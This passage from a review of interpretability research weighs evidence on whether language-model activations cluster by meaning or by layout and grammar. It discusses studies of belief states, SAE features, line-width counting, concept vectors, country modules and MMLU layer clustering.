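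So collapse is far from complete. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), an earlier study of hundreds of language models, reported that models move closer to collapse as they get larger and train longer, but Abrahao found no consistent trend with size. In Pythia models, the share of variance that lies between categories peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand training steps, then fell to 5–7%. It later rose again in four of the six model sizes, which did not happen in the artificial languages.

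Abrahao's result is compatible with the convexity argument, because that argument is about the whole distribution over next tokens rather than the one token that occurred. "The" can follow "in" or the end of a sentence, and the other words that could have come next are very different in the two cases. He also proves that, for categories of two tokens, vectors have to spread out if the choice between the tokens depends on the context.

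### Looking further ahead

Two contexts can give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for the tokens after it. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that repeatedly produces 0, then 1, then a random bit. If an observer starts at an unknown point and sees "01", the next bit must be the random one, so it is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the bit after it must be 0. If the observer sees "10" instead, either bit could be the random one. The next bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is 1 three times out of four.

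The convexity argument implies that "01" and "10" have the same vector. But a model could predict later bits more easily if some layer gave the two strings different vectors.

Shai and colleagues describe what an ideal observer would keep track of. The process has hidden states, such as "about to produce the random bit", and a belief state is the list of their probabilities given the text so far. If η is the current belief state, written as a row of numbers, then after token x it becomes

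η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)1).

T(x) contains the probability of moving from each hidden state to each other state while producing x. The denominator, where 1 is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

Researchers trained transformers on sequences from known processes and used linear regression to predict the true belief states from the activations. For one process with three hidden states, the belief states form a fractal pattern inside a triangle, and the regression recovered this pattern from the final layer's activations. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the regression no longer recovered the pattern.

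A second process was a better test, because many of its 36 belief states have the same next-token probabilities. The belief states could be recovered from all the layers together, but not from the last layer alone. The distances between the recovered states matched the distances between the true ones with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. They matched the distances between next-token probabilities with an R² of only 0.31.

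This is the best evidence for Flyxion's idea that activations reflect whole futures, but it isn't evidence about clusters. The regression finds the directions that best fit the belief states and leaves out the rest of the activation, so distances between the complete vectors could be quite different. The layer also matters. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that the middle of a transformer trained on the first process has a fractal pattern that doesn't match the belief states. Even if language models track belief states, the hidden states of natural text could include "inside a quiz" as well as "about chemistry".

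### Belief states in Gemma 2 9B

Nobody knows the hidden states of natural text, so researchers can't run the same regression on a large language model. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* looks for the expected shape instead. Belief states over three hidden states fill a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the points in between represent mixtures. More states give higher-dimensional versions of the triangle, called simplexes.

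The study started with 16,384 SAE features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. It grouped features whose directions lie in the same low-dimensional subspace, then fitted a simplex to each group's contribution to the activations. Thirteen groups fitted well enough for further tests. For comparison, the study also divided the features at random into groups of the same sizes, and three of these random groups passed the same screening.

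A triangle can also appear when three features simply respond to different kinds of text. In that case, the best single feature should predict the next token as well as the position within the triangle does. If the model really represents a mixture, the position should predict it better. Five of the 13 real clusters passed this test on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of the three null clusters did. (The caption of one table mentions a null cluster that passed, but the figures in the table show none.)

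This comparison is weak because there are only three null clusters. If five of the 16 clusters passed at random, all five would be real clusters about 29% of the time.

All five clusters that passed have grammatical labels, such as syntactic role, sentence complexity or grammatical person. This would favour the constraint view if the labels were reliable, but four of the five were too unreliable to qualify for the next test. That test pushed activations towards a chosen corner and checked whether the model's text changed to fit the corner's label. The null clusters scored between 0.15 and 0.36, and the real ones between 0.12 and 0.42.

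The grammatical-person cluster scored highest and was the only one that both passed the prediction test and qualified for steering. Even for this cluster, an automatic judge could rarely recognise second-person text from samples near the second-person corner. The study presents its results as preliminary, and they are too uncertain to help much in settling the dispute.

### Grouping predictions by their causes

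Another way to study the effects of training is to group predictions that depend on the same parts of the network. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), by Michaud and colleagues, does this with gradients. A prediction's gradient lists how much a small change in each weight would change the error. If two predictions rely on the same mechanism, changes to the same weights should affect both, so their gradients should point in similar directions.

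Michaud and colleagues computed gradients for 10,000 tokens in the smallest Pythia model they studied. They scored the similarity of each pair of gradients by the angle between them, from 0 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, and divided the tokens into 400 clusters. Most clusters contained repeated predictions of one token, usually for a coherent reason. Some clusters were more abstract. One contained different numbers, each continuing a numbered sequence.

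Two aspects of this method probably favour clusters based on form. Michaud and colleagues used only tokens that the model predicted correctly with a probability above about 90%, and text that such a small model can predict so confidently is likely to be formulaic. The gradient also depends on the correct token. In the notation above, the gradient of the error with respect to h is Σ_z q(z) w_z minus the row of W for the correct token, so the gradients for predictions of the same token share a term, whatever mechanism produced the predictions.

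The susceptibilities that Gordon and colleagues used to find their 510 clusters in Pythia-14M come from a similar idea. For a token in context and an attention head C, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov[φ_C(w), ℓ(w) − L(w)].

Here w are the model's weights, which vary slightly. φ_C(w) is a measurement of head C, ℓ(w) is the error on this token, and L(w) is the average error over all tokens. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. A high susceptibility therefore means the measurement of head C tends to rise when the model gets better at this token relative to others.

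To find clusters, they linked each token to the tokens with the most similar susceptibilities and looked for sets with many links inside and few leading out. The clusters cover several kinds of pattern:

| Pattern | Examples |
|---|---|
| One token with different roles, in separate clusters | "*" for multiplication and for emphasis in Markdown; "(" in a function call and before a multiple-choice option; "00" in a clock time and in a hexadecimal number |
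| Different tokens with one role, in the same cluster | "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject; letters that stand for variables after a multiplication sign |
| Markup and code | names inside closing HTML tags; the start of mathematics in LaTeX |
| Meaning | months and seasons; "people" and other plural nouns for groups |

The first row shows that the clusters reflect more than which token is present. Most of the examples Gordon and colleagues highlight concern form, but the last row is harder to classify because month names share a meaning and also tend to come after "in" or "on" and before a number.

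Of the 510 clusters, 259 matched an SAE feature, meaning that a feature from Pythia-70M responded unusually strongly to the cluster's tokens and weakly to tokens from other clusters. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into this rate, because several SAE features can respond to one token, while their method puts each token in at most one cluster. In larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, the clusters also held together better than random sets of tokens. Clustering the larger models from scratch gave fewer groups, between 241 and 358.

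The choice of text probably influenced the results. The sample had the same number of tokens from each of 13 collections, which included computer code, scientific papers and legal documents, so heavily formatted text made up a large part of it.

Their theory suggests the same thing. Like Zhao and Thrampoulidis, they apply singular value decomposition to a table of contexts and next tokens. Earlier work cited by Gordon and colleagues found patterns involving punctuation, infinitives and line breaks in the Pile, the mixed text collection used to train the Pythia models. Nearly the same mathematics produced concepts for the sentences about organisms but mostly constraints for the Pile, because the texts were different.

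### Counting the characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of how a model uses a constraint, in this case the width of a line. Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so a model that predicts such text has to detect from the tokens alone when a line is full. The paper investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, does this. Its experiments used varied prose with the original line breaks removed and new ones put in at widths from 15 to 150 characters, so the width had nothing to do with the subject.

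In the paper's main example, lines can have up to 50 characters. The current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", would take ten more, including the space before it and the full stop after it. It won't fit, so the model should predict a line break.

The model first counts the characters since the last line break. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. Almost all the differences between these averages lay in six dimensions, where the counts form a twisting curve. Ten features cover overlapping stretches of the curve. For example, one responds at around 35 to 55 characters. The model represents the width of earlier lines on a similar curve.

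Certain attention heads then compare the character count with the line width. They rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which gives a strong signal when the line is nearly full. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they give a good estimate of how many characters remain. Late in the network, the model represents the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

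When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the part of the activations that represents the count, the model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere. In the "aluminum" example, they replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they altered only the six dimensions. The model therefore uses its representation of the count, and the count is purely a matter of layout.

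The study also shows why the convexity argument is incomplete. Near the start of a long line, the next word hardly depends on whether the line has 10 characters so far or 20. Final vectors that depended only on the next token would be almost the same in both cases. The early layers still represent the two counts differently, and the difference becomes useful several words later.

But the counts lie along a continuous curve rather than in separate groups. They also take up only a few of the activation's dimensions, and two tokens with the same count can differ in almost everything else. A method that clusters whole activations by distance could easily miss the count, even though the model uses it to predict line breaks.

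## The case that clusters follow concepts

A model represents the character count, a property of layout, without sorting text into clusters. Meaning, however, does seem to produce clusters. Researchers who grouped the activations of early transformers found clusters of animals and clusters of countries, and recent experiments have changed a model's answers by editing its features for a single country. These studies provide good evidence that models represent concepts, but weaker evidence that concepts matter more than format, because most of them either kept the format of the text fixed or let it vary along with the subject.

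### Words and sentences in BERT

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) did something close to Elman's experiment on real text in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*. BERT is a 2018 Google model trained to fill in hidden words, so it uses the text on both sides of each word. The researchers ran news sentences through it, recorded each word's activation in context, and applied hierarchical clustering. People then judged whether the words in each cluster had something in common and, if so, named what they shared. The labelled data cover about a million word occurrences under 174 labels.

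Some clusters, such as those for kinds of animal and for demographic groups, matched no standard scheme of grammatical or semantic categories. Grammar alone is unlikely to explain these, since English treats the names of most animals much like other nouns. Several other clusters combined meaning with syntax or word form. Dalvi's group didn't control the format of the text. News sentences also tend to look alike on the page, so the clusters had little variation in layout to follow.

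In *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, Aharoni and Goldberg (2020) used much more varied text, drawn from five collections: software manuals, medical documents, European Union law, film subtitles and translations of the Koran. They averaged the activations of the tokens in each sentence and grouped these averages into five clusters without using the collection labels. They then matched each cluster to its most common collection and calculated the percentage of all sentences that came from the collection matched to their cluster. This was about 88% for BERT and about 54% for averaged vectors from word2vec, an older method that gives each word one vector regardless of context.

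Law and medicine are subjects, but the five collections also differ in style and formality, so this result does not show that the clusters follow subject alone. Aharoni and Goldberg use the word "domain" for a mixture of all three. European regulations have numbered articles and stock phrases, drug leaflets have fixed headings, and subtitles can be about anything. A line from a courtroom drama shares its subject with the law collection and its format with the subtitles, so checking where such lines are placed would be a better test than the overall score.

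Wettig and colleagues clustered web pages and scored the clusters against topic and format separately. Their clusters are still the best evidence of this type for the concept view, although they are clusters of whole documents.

### Groups in Llama and Qwen

In *Beyond Linear Concepts* (October 2026), Specht, Krey and colleagues searched for groups of token activations in newer models. For each layer, they took 100,000 tokens from English Wikipedia sentences and scaled the activations to length 1, as Liu had done. They then used UMAP to compress each activation to 50 numbers while keeping neighbours close together as far as possible. Finally, they used HDBSCAN to find dense regions of at least 50 tokens, leaving tokens in sparse regions ungrouped.

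The median share of tokens placed in a group was only 45%. Leaving so many out helps avoid a giant component like the one in Liu's graph. Specht and colleagues call every group a "concept", even one for the word "the", so we can't tell from the name what a group contains.

To find out, they had another language model, Mistral Small 24B, label each group as semantic, syntactic or mixed, based on the group's most frequent tokens, four example contexts and the most frequent next-token predictions. "Syntactic" covered punctuation, word endings, word fragments and position in the sentence as well as grammar and formatting, so it is broader than "constraint" as defined here.

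| Model | Groups, all layers | Semantic | Syntactic | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 9,398 | 45.7% | 45.1% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11,496 | 39.8% | 53.2% | 7.0% |

The semantic share is far larger than the components in Flyxion's manuscript would suggest. But the syntactic share is about as large in Llama and larger in Qwen, even though Wikipedia text should favour meaning. Wikipedia covers a wide range of subjects in much the same layout and contains little of the code, licences and question lists that dominate the lists of constraint clusters. The percentages count groups, not tokens, so they don't show which kind holds more of the data.

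The labels are unreliable. In a separate exercise, Specht and colleagues matched groups across different versions of a Llama model. One of the closest matches paired a group named "Name beginnings" with one named "Equality symbols", so either the match or a label was wrong. Another paired "Cricket terminology" with "Capitalized words". Both labels could be accurate, because cricket reports contain many player and team names, but the first would count as semantic and the second as syntactic.

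The labelling model also judged whether each group was better explained by the current token and the text before it or by the predictions for the next token. It chose the current token and earlier text for 93% of the groups in Llama and 96% in Qwen, and chose both explanations for the rest. This seems to count against Flyxion's view that activations group by what comes next, but the procedure was biased towards this answer. The instructions described the predictions as auxiliary evidence, and a list of similar words is much easier to name than a range of similar continuations.

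A better test of meaning in the same study used translations. Specht and colleagues clustered English and Mandarin text together, then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the two sentences in each of 5,000 translated pairs belonged to the same clusters. They used mismatched pairs as a control.

For Qwen3 8B, the overlap was 0.244 for real translations and 0.201 for mismatched pairs. For GPT-2, which was trained mainly on English, the two were almost identical. Some groups in Qwen therefore reflect something that stays the same when vocabulary and grammar change, most plausibly meaning. But mismatched pairs still had about four-fifths as much overlap as real translations. Real translations also tend to share punctuation and sentence structure, which could explain part of the small difference.

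### What it means for "animal" to be a vector

Clustering shows that some activations lie close together, but not what role a category such as "animal" plays in the model's calculation. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of that role based on the network's last step, which gives each token z the score w_z · h.

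Adding a vector v to h changes the score of each token z by w_z · v. Park and colleagues wanted a v that makes animal words more likely and changes nothing else. "Tiger" and "dog" have to keep their relative probabilities, so their scores must rise by the same amount. The scores of any two words that aren't animals, such as "car" and "flower", must also change by the same amount as each other. So w_z · v must have one value for all animals and another for all other words. With a suitable choice of origin, the second value is 0. Park and colleagues then chose the length of v so that the first value is |v|², which gives the category a specific vector rather than only a direction.

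They first rescale the space by whitening the word vectors, much as Liu and Han whitened activations for ICA Lens. In the rescaled space, the direction that raises the probability of a concept is also the direction in which its words differ from other words. For example, the vector from "king" to "queen" in the output matrix points the same way as the change in h that makes female words more likely.

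The definition leads to a prediction about hierarchies, which is easiest to see with three-number vectors.

| Category | Vector | Example word | Word's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | (1, 0, 0) | any animal below | |
| Mammal | (1, 1, 0) | dog | (1, 1, 0) |
| Bird | (1, −1, 0) | owl | (1, −1, 0) |
| Plant | (0, 0, 1) | oak | (0, 0, 1) |

Adding the animal vector to h raises the scores of "dog" and "owl" by 1 and does not change the score of "oak". Adding the mammal vector raises the score of "dog" by 2 and does not change the other two. The difference between the mammal and animal vectors is (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to the animal vector.

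The right angle follows from the definition of the animal vector, which must make animals more likely without favouring mammals over birds. Any direction that only distinguishes one animal from another, such as the step from "mammal" to "bird", must therefore be at a right angle to the animal vector. The same prediction applies only to what "mammal" adds to "animal", not to the whole mammal vector, whose cosine with the animal vector here is 0.71.

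Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 957 nested concepts in Google's Gemma, taking the hierarchy from WordNet, a hand-built database of word meanings. The 2025 version of their paper adds LLaMA-3. They report that the right angles appear as predicted, and that sibling categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish form the corners of a simple solid. In slides on the work, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) compared the cosines between the category vectors with the distances between the categories in WordNet, and concluded that the cosines reflect how the categories are related.

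### Right angles from random vectors

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object that much of this geometry would appear even without training. They replaced the trained output matrix with a random one, applied the same rescaling, and got the same right angles and solids.

A short calculation shows how meaningless vectors can pass the test. Suppose each word's vector consists of d independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and a category's vector is the average over its words. Let A be the average over n animals, and M the average over the m of them that are mammals. In the expansion of A · M, only the products of a mammal's vector with itself have a nonzero expected value. There are m of these, each with expected value d, so the expected value of A · M is md/(nm), or d/n. The expected value of |A|² is nd/n², which is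 also d/n, so A · (M − A) is zero on average.

The right angle in this example arises only because mammals are also counted as animals. Park and colleagues use a more elaborate estimate than a plain average, but the result with random matrices suggests that their estimate has the same problem.

The solids are even easier to get, because four points in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always form a tetrahedron, whatever they represent. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, an earlier forum post, makes this point with sets of unrelated words. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* also reports that "joy" and "sadness" are at right angles, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

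In their slides, Choe and colleagues show the cosines for shuffled vectors beside the real ones, though they don't answer the critique. This is a useful control because shuffled vectors have the same number of dimensions as the originals. It works best for categories that share no words. In the random example, the cosine between M and A is about √(m/n), or 0.5 if a quarter of the animals are mammals, so shared words alone can make a category resemble its parent. Birds and mammals share no words, so random vectors would give them a cosine near 0.

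An even cleaner test is to try the vector on words that weren't used to estimate it. If a vector estimated from "dog", "owl" and "trout" also picks out "tiger", the model must have learned something about animals, because a vector built from random numbers wouldn't do this. The objection therefore means that the right angles and solids can't count as evidence, but it doesn't show that models fail to represent animals.

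Even if it succeeded completely, Park and colleagues' work would provide little evidence about clusters of activations, because it used the output matrix and single-token words. It involved no prompt, so format could neither vary nor be held constant. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the question to intermediate layers and multi-token names, such as "Babe Ruth". The definition of "animal" also refers to the next word. A context gets a large animal component when an animal word is likely to follow, so the component reflects likely continuations as much as meaning.

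### Modules for countries and capitals

Intervening on a model while it runs gives stronger evidence that it uses concepts. Deng and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B on three kinds of task: naming the capital, currency and language of ten countries; translating 11 English words into three languages; and transforming eight verbs, such as by giving the past tense or the first letter. The model answered all of them correctly.

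For each prompt, they collected the five most active SAE features at each token in every layer. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activity over the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. They then removed features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text and split the remaining features into connected components. Liu split tokens into connected components in the same way. Usually two or three components had a much larger effect on the answer than the others, and these are the candidate modules.

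Choosing the right components took some manual work. For the country tasks, Deng and colleagues switched off components and observed how the answer changed. For the other tasks, they had to combine several components into one module. The published feature descriptions were little help. No component from the prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain, and some components for the word "beautiful" included features about Scotland.

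Once chosen, the country modules behaved as the concept view predicts. Asked for the capital of China, the model normally gives "Beijing" a probability of 97%. With the China module set to zero, the most likely answers were the capitals of other countries: Madrid (39%), Warsaw (10%) and Rome (9.5%). With the capital module set to zero, no answer was clearly the most likely, and "the", "China" and "Beijing" each got between 6% and 12%.

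Deng and colleagues then tried to produce specific wrong answers by switching off one module and amplifying another. If a prompt asks for China's language and they replace the China module with the Nigeria module, the model should answer "English", and it did so with a probability of 71%. Replacing both the country and the relation is harder. When they took a question about China's currency and put in the modules for Nigeria and capital, the model gave "Abuja" a probability of 70%. The average success rates were:

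| What they replaced | Country facts | Translation | Verb changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept (country, word or verb) | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation (such as capital or target language) | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

Whole modules worked better than single features. Using only the most influential feature for each country and relation reduced the three country scores to 83%, 83% and 75%. Most modules were also fairly specific. With modules for country facts switched off, the model got at least 93% of the answers right on average, including those about other countries and relations. The verb modules were less specific, and switching them off reduced accuracy to between 63% and 73%.

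All the prompts about capitals used one template, and only the country changed, so differences between the China and Nigeria modules can't come from layout. Differences between the relation modules could partly reflect wording, because a prompt about currencies is worded differently from one about capitals. But Deng and colleagues found the modules using prompts with worked examples, then tested them all on a differently worded prompt, a direct question without those examples. The modules therefore don't depend on one layout.

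This evidence does not show that concepts outweigh format. The method cannot compare the two because it filters out features active on more than 1% of text, which would include many features for general grammar and common layout. In preliminary experiments, switching these features off made the output incoherent in both grammar and meaning, which suggests that they matter a great deal.

The verb tasks also hint that the method finds some properties more easily than others. Replacing another relation with past tense, synonym or antonym never worked, while replacing one with "first letter" worked 81% of the time. Deng and colleagues suspect that attention heads handle relations like the past tense. If so, a search through SAE features in the residual stream would miss a part of grammar that the model handles well. A separate question is how far such interventions reveal what the model normally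 does.

### Moving between categories in a list

*Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models* (Leckie, Todd and Foster, September 2026) studies models that have to move from one concept to the next, whereas country modules show what happens when a prompt names only one. The paper reports experiments on five open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Each model responded 100 times to the same instruction, to name as many animals as possible in a comma-separated list.

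People given this task tend to name several related animals in a row, such as farm animals, and then switch to another kind. The models did the same, averaging two to three animals per run. Leckie and colleagues counted a switch whenever an animal shared no category with the one before it. An animal could belong to several categories. An alligator, for example, was both a reptile and a water animal.

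The researchers applied the Jacobian lens to four of the models. This tool estimates from an intermediate activation which words a model is likely to produce, now or later. A model was more likely to switch categories when the 25 highest-scoring words included fewer animals from the current category that it had not yet named. A category word such as "water" also gained strength over several items before the model switched to water animals, and peaked at the switch.

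A simpler explanation for the first result is that a model that has already named most of the farm animals has few left to name, whatever its activations look like. Leckie and colleagues checked this by comparing the lens with a plain count of the animals left in the category. In Gemma 2 9B, the lens predicted switches better than the count at most depths. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, it did so only in the last fifth of the layers, and in Qwen2.5 7B it did not do so at any depth. So the evidence for an internal store of related animals is good in Gemma 2 9B and weak in the other three models.

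They also tried to make a model switch categories in the middle of a run by adding a vector for a different category to its activation, then checked whether the next animal came from that category. With a vector averaged over the names of the target animals, this worked up to 68% of the time in Gemma 2 9B, at layer 40 of 42, where adding such a vector is close to raising the scores of the animals' names directly. A vector for a single category word, such as "water", worked up to 45% of the time, at layer 32. This second result is more interesting because a word for the category led the model to name animals in it.

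Another result fits the concept view less well. Leckie and colleagues trained a classifier on the activation just before each item to predict whether a switch was coming. The training and test data used different categories, so the classifier couldn't rely on particular kinds of animal. In Gemma 2 9B, it gave a higher score to a switch than to a non-switch 72% of the time. Pushing activations along the direction it had learned raised the share of switches from 29% to 70%, and pushing the other way reduced it to 7%. At the best layers of every model, the effect was clearly larger than that of random pushes of the same size. The direction seems to represent a step in making a list, regardless of which animals are on it.

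Every list contained only animal names separated by commas, so the format was constant. The layout allows another animal's name after both "shark" and "cow", yet the activations differ in ways that predict which kind of animal comes next. A strict constraint view, on which layout and grammar explain all the differences, can't account for this. But the activations at the two commas might still be much closer to each other than either is to those for a passage about sharks in a novel, and Leckie and colleagues didn't test any text from novels.

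## The case that both kinds of cluster occur, at different depths and scales

The activations in the animal lists reflected both the kind of animal and the approach of a switch, so researchers may not have to choose between topic and structure. The first part of the mixed view is that both kinds of cluster occur in the same model, and one clear example of each is enough to establish it. The second part is that the layer and the fineness of the grouping determine which kind a researcher sees. This is harder to establish because it requires predicting where each kind will appear.

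### Both kinds in one layer of Qwen

In 2026, one experimenter clustered activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model from Alibaba. The nearly 25 million activations came from the first 512 tokens of each of 50,000 documents in the Pile. The experimenter subtracted the mean, scaled each activation to length 1, and ran k-means with 64 clusters on a random sample of one million. They then did five rounds of splitting every cluster in two, which gave 2,048 small clusters.

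The first 64 clusters already included place names and biomedical terms, which are concepts, alongside drug codes, adjectives and verbs. A cluster of nouns split into physical things and social or abstract ones, and then into objects, spaces, groups and ideas. Among the 2,048 small clusters, one contained full stops at the ends of sentences, and another contained "org" in Java import statements.

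The word "in" is the most useful example because the token is the same in each cluster. One small cluster contained "in" after a verb, another at the start of a sentence, and a third in medical text. The first two follow grammar. The third seems to follow subject matter, though it could partly reflect the style of research papers, which supply much of the medical text in the Pile.

The experimenter picked these examples by hand and didn't count the clusters of each kind, so the examples show that both kinds exist in this layer but not which is more common.

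To test whether the clusters were coherent, the experimenter gave another language model two sets of 20 snippets, one from a single cluster and the other from 20 different clusters. Over 500 trials, the model picked out the single-cluster set about 97% of the time. When the test used features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 65,536 features instead of clusters, the model succeeded only about 79% of the time.

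The experimenter cautions that this comparison may favour the clusters, because it used the 20 best examples of each cluster or feature. One of the 64 large clusters had about 161,000 candidates, so its 20 best were extremely typical, while an SAE feature had only about 39, so its 20 best included weak ones. The test also can't distinguish concepts from constraints. Twenty snippets that all highlight the word "in" will look coherent whether the cluster follows grammar, medicine or just the word.

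The experimenter also replaced activations with cluster centroids, adjusted to keep the original distance from the overall mean. One prompt ended with "import java", which the model normally continued with another package in the java family. When the "org" centroid replaced the last activation, the model continued with a package in the org family. Another prompt stopped mid-sentence, after "was". Given the centroid for final full stops, the model started a new sentence with a capital letter.

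In both examples, the centroid contained enough information to redirect the text that followed. Neither example involved a topic, so they don't show that a centroid for biomedical terms would have a similar effect. The "org" cluster is also more specific than a layout constraint, since "org" and "java" can fill the same position in an import line.

### Coarse and fine clusters

In *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rumbelow (2026) offers an explanation of why the same activations can form different clusters at different scales. The method subtracts the mean, scales each activation to length 1, and compares it with stored examples. If the nearest example is within a chosen distance, the activation joins that example's region. Otherwise, it becomes a new example with its own region. Reducing the distance increases the number of regions, from 203 to 20,295 in layer 12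 of Gemma 2 2B.

If each activation is a weighted sum of features, two activations are close together when they share the features with the largest weights. Rumbelow gives the example of colour words whose activations depend mostly on the colour, less on the language and least on the grammatical role. Coarse regions would each contain one colour in both French and English. Finer regions would separate the languages, and even finer ones would separate the grammatical roles.

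The same reasoning applies to layout and subject. Suppose each layout feature has a weight of 3, each subject feature has a weight of 1, and all the features are at right angles. The activations at the colons in a chemistry quiz and a history quiz differ only in subject, so they are √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4, apart. Those in a chemistry quiz and a chemistry textbook differ only in layout, so they are √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2, apart. If the maximum distance is 2, the two quizzes share a region and the textbook has its own, but if it is 1, all three are separate.

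No distance cutoff groups the two chemistry activations without also including the history quiz. Finer clusters separate subjects only within each layout, so chemistry never forms a single cluster. If subject had the larger weight instead, the coarse clusters would follow subject and the finer ones would separate layouts within each subject. Anyone who holds the mixed view therefore still has to say which property has the larger weight.

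The clusters in Qwen partly fit this account. All three clusters for "in" came from one of the original 64, so the word mattered more than its context. But "is", "was", "are" and "be" each appeared on both sides of a split in the verb cluster, which suggests that the divisions aren't always so clear.

Rumbelow tested the regions on 500 concepts from the AxBench benchmark, ranging from biographical information to debugging tools, using an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. For each concept, Rumbelow used labelled texts to find the region that best indicated it, then tested that region on new texts. With 5,796 regions, a text with the concept scored higher than a text without it about 94% of the time on average. The best SAE method scored 91%, but a classifier that only counted words scored 93%, so vocabulary alone could account for most of the regions' success.

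In another test, a classifier used the share of a text's tokens that fell into each region to predict labels such as a person's profession, the topic of a news story or the programming language of some code. With 203 regions, it was 82% as accurate as a classifier trained on the activations themselves, and with 20,295 regions it was 90.5% as accurate. Together, the regions therefore contain a good deal of information about both subject and form.

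The regions are partly arbitrary, because whichever activation arrives first becomes the example for its region. Rumbelow processed the same data in five orders and matched up the regions across runs. The 20% of regions that Rumbelow's formula ranked most reliable had an average cosine similarity of 0.80–0.83 with their counterparts. For the least reliable 20%, the average was about 0.6.

### Exam questions, layer by layer

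The effect of depth is easier to study when the layout of the prompts hardly changes. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) used 9,181 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from MMLU, an exam for testing language models. They recorded the activation at every layer for the prompt's last token, which comes just before the model has to answer A, B, C or D. Some prompts contained only the question, while others had up to five worked examples before it. They also fine-tuned the models on similar questions and tested them without examples.

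The researchers' clustering method finds areas where activations are densely packed. It merges two of these areas when the gap between them could be due to chance, so the researchers don't have to choose the number of clusters. They compared the clusters with groupings of the questions by subject and by correct answer, using the adjusted Rand index, which measures how closely two groupings match in which pairs of questions they put together. The index is about 0 when the match is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

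| Model | Match with subject, five examples, best early layer | Match with answer letter, five examples, late layers | Match with answer letter, fine-tuned, late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.82 | below 0.05 | about 0.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.72 | 0.35–0.40 | about 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.63 | below 0.05 | about 0.20 |

In Llama 3 8B with five examples, 75 of the 77 clusters at layer 4 contained mostly questions on one subject. Clusters for related subjects were close together, with medicine and biology in one group and mathematics, physics and chemistry in another. After layer 16 of 32, the number of clusters fell to between 10 and 20. In the fine-tuned models, the largest of these late clusters grouped questions by answer letter.

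The late clusters in the fine-tuned models probably follow the models' own answers closely, even though their scores for answer letters look low. The scores compare the clusters with the correct answers, and the models made mistakes. If each model's clusters matched its own answers perfectly and its mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong letters, the models' accuracies of 65%, 78.5% and 62% would give scores of about 0.28, 0.51 and 0.24. The actual scores are only a little lower.

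In these late layers, the activations cluster by answer letter, not by the question's subject or format. This supports the argument that training brings the final vectors together when the same token is likely to come next, but not the constraint view as defined here, because the layout allows all four letters.

The evidence that the early clusters reflect subject is less secure. MMLU supplies five worked examples for each subject, and Doimo and colleagues drew their examples from this set. If each question came with examples from its own subject, as is usual with MMLU, then questions on the same subject shared much of their prompt. The shared text could bring their activations together even if the model had no general representation of, say, chemistry. It would also explain why the clusters matched the subjects better as the researchers added examples.

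Doimo and colleagues instead suggest that a longer, relevant prompt helps the model identify the subject earlier. Giving every question its own set of examples would help show whether they are right. Without any examples, the match between clusters and subject was below 0.27 in all three models. Even that match could partly reflect wording, since MMLU's questions on moral scenarios, for instance, all begin the same way.

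*Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) gives another reason to doubt the early peak. It compares the 500 most active neurons, the individual units of a network, for different subjects. At layer 5, nearly all pairs of subjects shared many of these neurons. At layer 25, similar subjects shared far more than dissimilar ones, and by layer 35 the difference had faded again. The paper measures overlap between sets of neurons, not clusters of activations, so its result doesn't strictly conflict with the early peak. But together the two results suggest that the best layer for finding subjects depends on what researchers measure.

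### Later evidence on depth

The change in the later layers has held up better. In *Isotropy Cliffs*, Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026) tested five models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. In each model, clusters by answer letter appeared abruptly in the middle or late layers. On easy science questions, the match between the clusters and the correct letters in Qwen3 8B rose from 0.16 at layer 23 to 0.88 at layer 24. In Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.25 to 0.62 between layers 16 and 17, about the depth where the clusters changed in Llama 3 8B.

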